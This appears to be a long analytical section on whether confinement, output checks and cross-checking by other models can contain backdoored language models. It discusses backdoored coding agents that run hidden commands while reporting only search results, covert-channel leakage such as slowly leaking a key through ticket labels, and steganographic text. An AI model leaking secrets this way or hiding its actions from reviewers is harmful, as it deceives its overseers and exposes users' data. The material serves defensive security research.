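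*CONTINUITY* (2026), which presents another set of controls for agents, distinguishes between a model proposing an action, a control authorising it, and the action taking effect. Its attack tests all assume a compromised model and count only harm from actions that take effect. By that measure, a model that repeatedly proposes deleting a database does no harm if the gateway refuses every time. But the paper acknowledges that the model "may still produce harmful text, bad recommendations, or denial of service".

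The same backdoor can cause more than one kind of harm. One of the commands that Syros and colleagues trained coding agents to run gives an attacker remote access, but it needs a network connection, which a sandbox can block. Another deletes the files in the user's working folder. Coding agents often need to delete files there, so forbidding deletion would interfere with their work. The user could limit the damage by keeping a separate copy of the files or requiring approval for large deletions. Reading the agent's reply might not reveal the attack, because in one of the team's examples the agent runs the attacker's command during an ordinary search and reports only the search results.

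### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have worried since the early 1970s about programs that leak secrets through permitted behaviour. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. For example, a firm might run an outside company's tax program on its accounts. Even if the program can open only the files the firm gives it, it may "not perform as advertised", or may leak the accounts to the program's owner.

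Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad results short of certifying the program. But he noted that bad results at least leave the customer with evidence, which could support a claim for compensation. This is less reassuring with a language model, because a planted error can look like an ordinary one. A leak usually leaves no sign at all. Lampson called the task of preventing leaks the confinement problem, and described three ways for data to escape:

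- **Storage.** The program saves the data in a file that its owner can read later.
- **Legitimate channels.** The program's owner is supposed to receive some information, such as a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in it. A bill between £100.00 and £199.99 has 10,000 possible values, enough to reveal a four-digit PIN.
- **Covert channels.** The program uses something that was never meant to carry information. For instance, it can switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same computer can read a message in the changes of speed.

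People now often use "covert channel" for any way of leaking information through behaviour that the rules permit, which would include the bill.

Lampson's solution was "masking", in which the customer decides what goes into each channel. The customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the program's owner could accept or refuse it. To mask a channel such as processing speed, the operating system might have to slow the program down. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

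Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought closing covert channels seemed to carry "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Modern designers often leave covert channels out of scope. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock sandbox, for example, is not meant to stop them.

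### How much an answer can leak

Suppose the online shop uses a suspect model only to sort support tickets. The ticket software accepts one of eight labels, such as "refund" or "late delivery", and rejects everything else. A choice between eight labels can carry at most three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of eight things. If the model is trying to leak a secret of *b* bits using *k* labels, the number of answers *n* that it needs is:

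$$
n \ge \frac{b}{\log_2 k}
$$

Each of eight labels can carry 3 bits, so the model must label at least 86 tickets to leak a 256-bit encryption key (256/3 ≈ 85.3). If the model can also fail to answer, the attacker gets a ninth signal, and 81 tickets are enough.

A leak on every ticket would be easy to notice because the labels would depend on the key instead of the tickets, and about seven in eight would be wrong. A slower leak could be much harder to spot. If the model leaks on only one ticket in a hundred, it can send the key in 8,600 tickets while mislabelling fewer than 1% of them. At a shop that receives 1,000 tickets a day, the key would leak in under nine days.

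The shop could change its key regularly, but it should not wait until the 80th answer. By then the attacker could have 240 of the 256 bits, and a computer could try all 65,536 possibilities for the rest almost instantly. After 40 answers, at least 136 bits would still be unknown, far too many to guess. Small secrets are harder to protect this way. Five answers are enough to leak a four-digit PIN, and a single label can reveal whether the company is about to be sold.

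The model might also leak information through how long it takes to answer. The ticket software could prevent this by releasing every label after the same delay, but the delay would have to be at least as long as the slowest answer takes, which is a small version of Lipner's performance penalty.

Free text can carry much more. A model that can end an email with either "Kind regards" or "Best wishes" can hide one bit in that choice, and it makes many such choices in a paragraph. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), methods for hiding data in a model's text can come close to using all of the text's entropy, a measure of how freely the model can choose its words.

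Researchers have trained models to hide secrets in natural-looking text. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) got models to send 32-bit secrets with 87% accuracy, or over 97% when they combined three outputs by majority vote. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) used 32 tokens for a secret of the same size and recovered it exactly in 15% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and training. At one bit per token, a 256-bit key would fit into about 190 words, so one customer email could be long enough to hold a copy, though the attacker might need several copies to correct errors.

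These leaks can happen only if the model has access to the secret and someone outside reads the output. A model that never sees an access key cannot leak it. Keeping the model off the internet is less reliable, because staff may publish what it writes. Westphal and colleagues point out that an organisation could then broadcast its secrets to anyone who knows the code.

Information-flow control can block such a leak, but a shop that needs free-text replies can't always accept its restrictions. Inspecting the model's internal numbers may offer another defence. Westphal and colleagues found that simple classifiers extracted a secret from these numbers up to 33% more accurately in altered models than in the originals.

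### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive code

Bad content can do harm without a hidden message. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether irrelevant political details affect the security of a model's code. The researchers ran the released version of DeepSeek-R1 directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They gave it 50 coding tasks, each in 121 wordings, and repeated every prompt five times, or 30,250 prompts in all. The wording might say that the code was for a bank, or for an organisation based in Tibet.

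Another language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 randomly chosen answers the same way, and the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no extra details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

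Each wording produced only 250 answers, so the 27.2% for Tibet means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the normal rate is exactly 19% and the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a rise this large for about one wording in 1,000, so there would be roughly a 10% chance of seeing at least one among the 121 wordings. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong more generally, which makes chance less likely, but it gives no rates for these groups. The scoring model could also have caused part of the difference if it scored code on political topics more harshly, and 85 human scores are too few to rule this out for each topic.

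In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration page. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% either protected passwords with insecure methods or did not protect them at all. Websites for a football fan club had some flaws, but much less serious ones.

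These results do not show that DeepSeek planted a backdoor. An attacker would want reliable, usable flaws, but most of the code for the Tibetan control system was not vulnerable, and one insecure program in CrowdStrike's examples was not valid code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on Chinese political rules may have accidentally taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this also affected the code it wrote. Whether or not the flaws were deliberate, the customer has an insecure website, and an access policy would not have prevented that.

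### Planted flaws among ordinary mistakes

Naming an industry seems to matter less. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) compared neutral coding requests with requests that mentioned one of eight important sectors, including defence, banking and nuclear power. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written for neutral requests and 11.4% of those written for requests that named a sector. The difference was not statistically significant, and no single sector stood out. The study neither confirms nor contradicts CrowdStrike's result, because it did not test political terms and DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts it was given.

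Normal error rates like these can hide a backdoor. Suppose a company accepts 1,000 AI-written programs a year and its scanner flags 14% of them. The number flagged would average 140 a year and typically vary by about 11 either way. Five flaws in the right places could be enough to let an intruder in, but if a backdoor added five a year, the company could not tell from the total, even if the scanner caught them all.

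Researchers have also planted this behaviour on purpose. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model altered to be three times as likely to write vulnerable code on a chosen type of hardware as elsewhere, given identical requests. Its scores on two general tests stayed similar across machines. As with CertiK's Mac backdoor, an audit on the wrong machine would miss the problem, and an access policy would not catch it on any machine.

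Biased prose is harder to measure because there may be no agreed right answer. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with each other instead. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of the comparison models significantly more than usual on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about American politics. Most of the comparison models were Western, so the result shows a difference in viewpoint but not which answers were accurate. A version of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon did not show this difference, so a buyer should test the version it will use.

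### A poisoned part in a clean system

An organisation whose AI system contains several models might hope that the clean ones will neutralise a bad one. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, tested this with systems that answer questions about recorded speech. An encoder turns the sound into numbers, and a connector translates these for a language model, which writes the answer. One backdoor made the system call the speaker angry whenever the recording contained a typewriter click lasting about a fifth of a second.

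When the researchers trained the whole system on poisoned data, this backdoor worked 93.7% of the time. They then kept only the poisoned encoder and trained the other two parts on clean data, much as a developer might build a product around a downloaded component. The backdoor still worked 63.5% of the time. On ordinary recordings, the system identified emotions correctly 67.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for a fully clean system, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

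Fortier and colleagues found that the backdoor spread in only one of the cases they tried, and they call such spread "rare". Similar backdoors for transcription, gender and age failed when they reused the poisoned encoder. When they reused a poisoned connector or language model, the emotion backdoor succeeded 19.1% and 17.2% of the time, respectively, close to the one in six expected from random guessing. The transcription backdoor never succeeded in either case. Their language model had only 1.1 billion parameters.

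Their hypothesis is that clean training corrects a backdoor when the right answer is clear. A transcript that reads "This is a malicious sentence" plainly contradicts the recording. But a voice could be either afraid or angry, so clean examples do less to correct a false "angry" label. If so, backdoors may be more likely to survive clean training on ambiguous tasks.

Segmentation would not have stopped the emotion backdoor. The encoder is supposed to send numbers to the connector, and an enforcement point between them could inspect only those numbers. Giving each part its own account and sandbox would limit what else an attacker could do, but the false answer would still get through.

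### Checking the output

People who favour confinement can reply that an organisation should treat each output as an unverified request. Something outside the model would check each proposed refund, program or timetable before anyone relies on it.

Checking an answer sometimes takes much less computation than finding it. Suppose a school asks a model to produce a timetable for 900 lessons. Finding a valid timetable may be hard, but a short program can confirm almost instantly that no teacher, class or room has two lessons at once. A backdoored model could still choose a valid timetable that favours one teacher or encodes a secret. The check leaves the model no choice of output only when there is exactly one correct answer, as when it sorts a list of different numbers.

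For the kettle refund, the shop could ask the customer to return the kettle and have warehouse staff switch it on. This adds postage and a few days' delay, but the shop no longer relies on the model to determine whether the complaint is true.

Ordinary software tests are useful but easy to evade. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with those expected, so they may miss anything extra that the program does. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) describes malicious additions to AI-written hardware designs. These additions do not affect a design's normal logic, and they pass every check in the usual test program.

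Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can look for known kinds of flaws even in parts that tests never reach, but its coverage is uneven. In the SecDrift study, two popular scanners found nothing in six of the nine types of task. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran then read 90 programs from those six groups and found vulnerabilities in 24, all of which the scanners had missed. These included 14 of the 15 programs from tasks where the risk was cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. All 15 programs that had to check a website's security certificate were secure.

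Nobody had planted these flaws, but an attacker who can run the same scanners could plant a type they miss. Human review is also fallible, since the two authors initially disagreed about 15 of the 90 programs. Still, a reviewer who knows that a scanner is weak at detecting cross-site scripting can concentrate on code that displays text from users.

A stricter check can reject any program that does not come with enough evidence of its safety. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) treats the model as a possible attacker and has the agent run the model's code only after it passes a type checker, a program that confirms that each operation suits the data it receives. Here the types also track secrets, so the checker rejects code that would send a secret file to the network.

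Machine-checked proof goes further, because a proof checker can confirm that a program meets a written specification, whoever wrote the program or the proof. Unless the checker has a bug, a backdoored model cannot get a false proof accepted. The weak point is the specification. If it requires only that users enter the right password to log in, a program could meet it and still copy every password into a file for the attacker. People have to think of that possibility and rule it out in the specification, and few organisations put that much effort into everyday software.

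Fixed output formats are relatively easy to enforce. Restricting a model to eight labels for tickets limits how much information it can leak and keeps it from inserting instructions into its answer. But the software that enforces the format can't check whether "late delivery" is the right label for a ticket.

### Advice and intelligence analysis

Some work takes about as much effort to check reliably as to do. Banerjee and Aarne worry about intelligence systems that consistently underestimate an adversary's capabilities, and about briefings that favour a foreign power. Suppose a model turns 400 reports into a two-page summary. An analyst can quickly compare each quoted fact with its source, but would have to read all 400 reports to find out whether the model left out the 11 that contradict its conclusion.

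Analysts can check forecasts against what later happens, but this is slow. If a model gives a 20% chance to events that happen 40% of the time, analysts would typically need 30 to 40 outcomes to be reasonably sure something is wrong. If a backdoor affects forecasts about only one country, there might not be that many outcomes for years, and governments may act on the first few forecasts.

Random audits would help somewhat. An agency could have people redo 5% of the summaries without seeing the model's version. If a backdoor slants ten summaries a year, the chance that the audit includes at least one of them is about 40%. The auditors would still have to decide whether the model's version is slanted or reflects a different judgement. An agency could instead use the model only to find relevant reports and have people assess them, but the model could still omit some of the reports.

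Confinement is a poor defense against a backdoor in a model that gives advice. It can keep the model from stealing files or sending orders, but the backdoor can still do harm through the advice, because people consult the model expecting its advice to influence them.

### An experiment on a full deployment

No published experiment seems to have run a model with a known weight backdoor inside a full zero-trust deployment and measured the harm that remained. *Kerkoporta*, a study by Syros and colleagues, comes closest. It ran backdoored models in three real coding tools, but did not test whether tighter permissions or human approval would have prevented the damage. It also recommends sandboxing and least privilege without measuring the effect of either. Fokou and Commey tested controls, but used scripted requests instead of a backdoored model.

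The missing experiment could use five versions of one model, one clean and four with backdoors, each for a different kind of harm: forbidden requests, bad refunds, flawed code, and secrets hidden in text. Researchers would put each version to work in a simulated company with short-lived credentials, a sandbox, information-flow labels, and checks on every request. The people running the company would not know which version they had or what the triggers were.

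The researchers would repeat the same work without the limits, with the limits, and with the limits plus output checks. They would count files lost, money paid out, flaws that reached the finished software, and secrets an outside reader recovered. Running the clean version would show how many flaws occur anyway and how much ordinary work the limits prevent.

All three conditions should use the same harness. Syros and colleagues trained one set of backdoors on records from Claude Code, where the smaller model's attack success rate was 97%. Without any added defences, the rate fell to 74% in a tool called Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex. If researchers compared an unprotected agent in Claude Code with a protected one in Codex, they could mistake the effect of changing tools for the effect of the protections.

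The experiment would also need enough triggered runs to make a low measured rate of harm meaningful. If 300 independent runs produced no harm of a particular kind, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. That limit might be good enough for a refund agent with a daily limit on refunds, but not for an agent that could shut down a hospital's systems.

The limits would probably stop nearly all the forbidden requests but do little about the flawed code, so the effect of the output checks would be the most informative result. If the checks cut the share of planted flaws reaching the finished software from 90% to 5%, an organisation could reasonably use an untrusted model for some moderately important software. If most of the flaws still got through, it would need much better evidence about the model itself before letting it write anything important.

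## Can other models check a suspect model?

A second model can expose a backdoor in the first if it doesn't have the same backdoor and somebody can tell a suspicious disagreement between them from an ordinary one. Neither condition is easy to guarantee. Models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes, and buyers can rarely find out which data or earlier models two models have in common.

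### Comparing models and separating the checker

NCSC-NZ recommends that developers use "ensemble methods", which involve training several models on the same problem, with different datasets or different parts of one dataset, and comparing the results. Suppose a bank trains five fraud detectors, each on records from a different supplier, and one supplier has marked every transfer to a certain account as legitimate. That supplier's detector will pass a transfer that the other four flag, so staff know to check that supplier's records. The agencies warn that the method is complex and needs more resources, so it may not be practical where the risk is low.

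A company that downloads a finished language model can't do this, but it can have a different model check the output. A senior telecoms architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues wants separate AI systems to write code and its tests, much as programmers shouldn't be the only testers of their own work. If one system does both jobs, "you test what you implemented and not what you should". Interviewees in educational technology and financial analytics already check one model's output with another. The study describes this practice but doesn't measure how many faults it catches.

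Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government could buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, so that its employees can use each company's models to check the others' work. They overstate the benefit when they write that this "ensures" the other models are trustworthy if one developer is compromised. The claim may hold for a malicious insider at one company, but all three companies could collect the same poisoned web pages.

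A second model is most useful while the first is in use, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger for the bad behavior. If a phrase in a bank's files makes its coding model write a flawed login page, a clean model that reviews the page may spot the flaw. But a second model can't supply missing facts. If it reads a false complaint about a kettle, it has no better way than the first model to find out whether the kettle works.

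### How a second compiler exposes a compromised one

Software engineers have a much more precise check of this kind for compilers. In 1998 Henry Spencer briefly proposed using a second compiler to detect attacks like Thompson's. David A. Wheeler developed the idea into a method called diverse double-compiling. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proves that the method works under stated assumptions.

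In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have been built from its own source code by a copy of itself. The check then has three steps:

1. The tester compiles the suspect's source code with an unrelated second compiler. The resulting file will differ from the suspect's, because each compiler translates code in its own way. But if the suspect is honest, the two programs should behave identically, since they come from the same source code.
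2. The tester uses this new program to compile the source code again. It should produce exactly what an honest suspect would produce, which is a copy of the suspect.
3. The tester compares that copy with the suspect, bit by bit. If they match, the suspect contains nothing that is missing from its source code. If they differ, either somebody has tampered with the suspect or one of the assumptions is wrong.

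Two C compilers will turn a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into different files, but both files will print 4. In Wheeler's method, the program is itself a compiler, so the two compiled versions each output another file, and the tester can compare those outputs exactly.

Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and also used it to detect a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The second compiler can be slow and can contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this check. A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless, so people still have to read it.

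This doesn't carry over directly to models, because two sound models often give different answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on only 319 of 1,000 items. A tester who treated every disagreement as a sign of tampering would have had to investigate the other 681, even though nobody had tampered with the models.

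Wheeler's method also only has to work on one input, the compiler's source code. A language model can receive an unlimited number of prompts, and two models that agree on a million of them may still differ on the one that contains a backdoor's trigger. Retraining the model from its original data would be the nearest equivalent to double-compiling, but it wouldn't remove a backdoor that came from the data.

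The advice on choosing a second compiler is more useful for models. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) recommends a separate implementation that no version of the suspect has compiled. An older version of the suspect is a weaker check, because an attacker could have compromised a common ancestor. An unrelated compiler written long before the suspect is a good choice, since its developers are unlikely to have planted a trigger for a program that didn't exist yet.

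A model can't have learned from poisoned text that appeared online after its training ended. A buyer could therefore keep an older model, with a reliable record of its date, to check suspect models. However, an older model will usually be less capable and may miss a subtle flaw.

### The value of independence

Suppose an organisation uses three models and goes with the majority, and each model has a 5% chance of being compromised. (The 5% is only for illustration, as nobody knows the real figure.) If the compromises are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are compromised is:

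$$
3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.007
$$

That is about 0.7%, a large improvement on 5%. Now suppose that half of each model's risk comes from a shared source, such as a poisoned dataset that all three developers used. There is a 2.5% chance that this source compromises all three at once. If it doesn't, each model still has a separate risk *q* of about 2.6%, which keeps its total risk at 5%. The chance of a compromised majority is then:

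$$
0.025 + 0.975\left[3q^2(1-q) + q^3\right] \approx 0.027
$$

The majority is now compromised 2.7% of the time, and the shared source accounts for nearly all of that. More models hardly help:

| | Majority of three compromised | Majority of five compromised | All three compromised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent risks | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Half the risk shared | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

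The last column matters to an organisation that investigates whenever one model disagrees with the others, as NCSC-NZ advises, because a single clean model could then be enough to trigger an investigation. There would be no clean model in about one in 8,000 cases if the risks were independent, compared with about one in 40 with the shared source, which is 200 times as often.

The real difference is probably even larger. Unrelated attackers would choose different triggers, so two models they compromised separately would rarely misbehave on the same input, but a backdoor from a shared source is likely to have the same trigger in every model.

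### How often models make the same mistakes

Engineers have already tried to get reliability from independent software through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority result. Wheeler's dissertation describes an experiment, published in 1986, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One possible reason is that some parts of a task are hard for everyone.

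Language models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

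Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

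$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2(0.56)} \approx 1.4
$$

Here *n* is the number of models and ρ̄ is the average correlation. By this measure, three leading models from three companies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

A second model is still useful at that level of correlation. Suppose two models each make 80 mistakes in 1,000 choices. With a correlation of 0.56, the second would repeat about 48 of the first's mistakes, compared with about six if their errors were independent. It would disagree with the first on the other 32, which a person could then check. But it would also disagree with 32 of the first's correct choices, so the first would be wrong in only half of the disagreements.

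Weaker models offer more independence. In the same study, the average correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. A small model that errs 34% of the time would disagree with about 44 of the first model's 80 mistakes, but it would also dispute about 300 correct choices. An organisation might accept that rate of false alarms for a few important decisions a week, but probably not for every change to its software.

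A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. Kohli's nine-model panel was right 77.7% of the time on one dataset, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap, with a majority of 15 models right 84.3% of the time and the best single model right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the majority's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. An organisation would do better to use its best model and treat disagreement among the models as a reason to consult a person or a reliable document.

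These studies measured accidental errors, so they don't show that a backdoor in one company's model also exists in another's. Wheeler makes this distinction for compilers, arguing that two compilers may well have the same bug by accident but are extremely unlikely to contain the same malicious code that way.

Shared mistakes still help an attacker, who can try several versions of a planted flaw on one leading model and choose one that it misses. Other leading models are then more likely than chance to miss it too. An organisation can measure this weakness by planting several kinds of flaw in its own code and counting how many the reviewing model finds. It should do this alongside the usual tests and static analysis, since those tools may easily find a flaw that the model misses.

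### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Two models could also have the same hidden behaviour because one learned from the other's output. One student model, for example, learned to answer in French from another model's lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and train a student on the numbers alone. The student then often names cats when asked for its favourite animal.

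Those numbers would look harmless to any reader, so filtering the data for suspicious content would not help. A buyer who wants an independent checker needs to know whether such traits can pass between different companies' models.

The evidence conflicts, but transfer through numbers seems to be weak or absent between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from a Qwen model that was skilled at counting letters. The Nemotron model's counting did not improve, although a Qwen student's did. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found some transfer between families. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers,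 up from none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student did so in 57% to 80% of its answers. The researchers trained one student per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain.

However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Its experiments used models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so they differ from the products that organisations buy.

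Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable way to pass on behaviour. In their experiments, it occurred when they trained an adapter but not when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the 8.9% before training. The effect is therefore fragile, but a test without the standard instructions could miss the trait.

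Ordinary text may be a greater danger than numbers. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues hid a trait in natural-language training data, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that the trait passed between model families. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. If two developers bought training text written by the same compromised model, both of their models might pick up the trait.

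### The lineage data a buyer needs

Two models most predictably share a fault when they come from the same base model. Suppose a hospital uses one model to write code and another to review it, from two suppliers that fine-tuned the same open model. If that open model has a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, both products probably have it. The flawed code may even include the trigger phrase, in which case the reviewer would read it too. *Hidden Clones*, a 2026 paper on vision-language models, shows that a large family of closely related models can count for only about one effective vote, although a simple majority vote counts every member.

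To judge whether a checker is independent, the hospital would need to know:

- the base model of each product, and every later fine-tune, merge or quantized copy, with hashes;
- which other models wrote, rated or filtered the training data;
- where the datasets came from, when the developer collected them, and which contractors supplied the fine-tuning data;
- who packaged the files, since the same volunteer could put an altered chat template into both.

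An AI bill of materials could hold most of this, but few publishers provide enough detail. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each piece of synthetic data, which would address the second point. Complete separation is unrealistic for public web data because most large developers collect many of the same pages. But if researchers find poisoned text in a repository, the hospital can still ask whether both suppliers used it.

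If suppliers won't answer, the hospital can look for signs that its models share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the models. Two Llama models with a known relationship agreed on 97% of such questions. The hospital could run the same comparison on a few hundred questions that both of its models get wrong. If the models nearly always choose the same wrong answer, the hospital should treat them as one model until the suppliers explain why. A low rate is less informative, because two models that make very different mistakes could still have learned the same backdoor from 250 documents.

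A second model therefore adds the most assurance when it has a different base model, the suppliers can document separate sources of fine-tuning data, and the hospital has tested it on planted flaws. Such a model protects best against a swapped file or an insider at one supplier. If the hospital can't establish where the second model came from, it can still use that model to catch ordinary mistakes, but it shouldn't treat agreement between the two models as a reason to give the first one more access.
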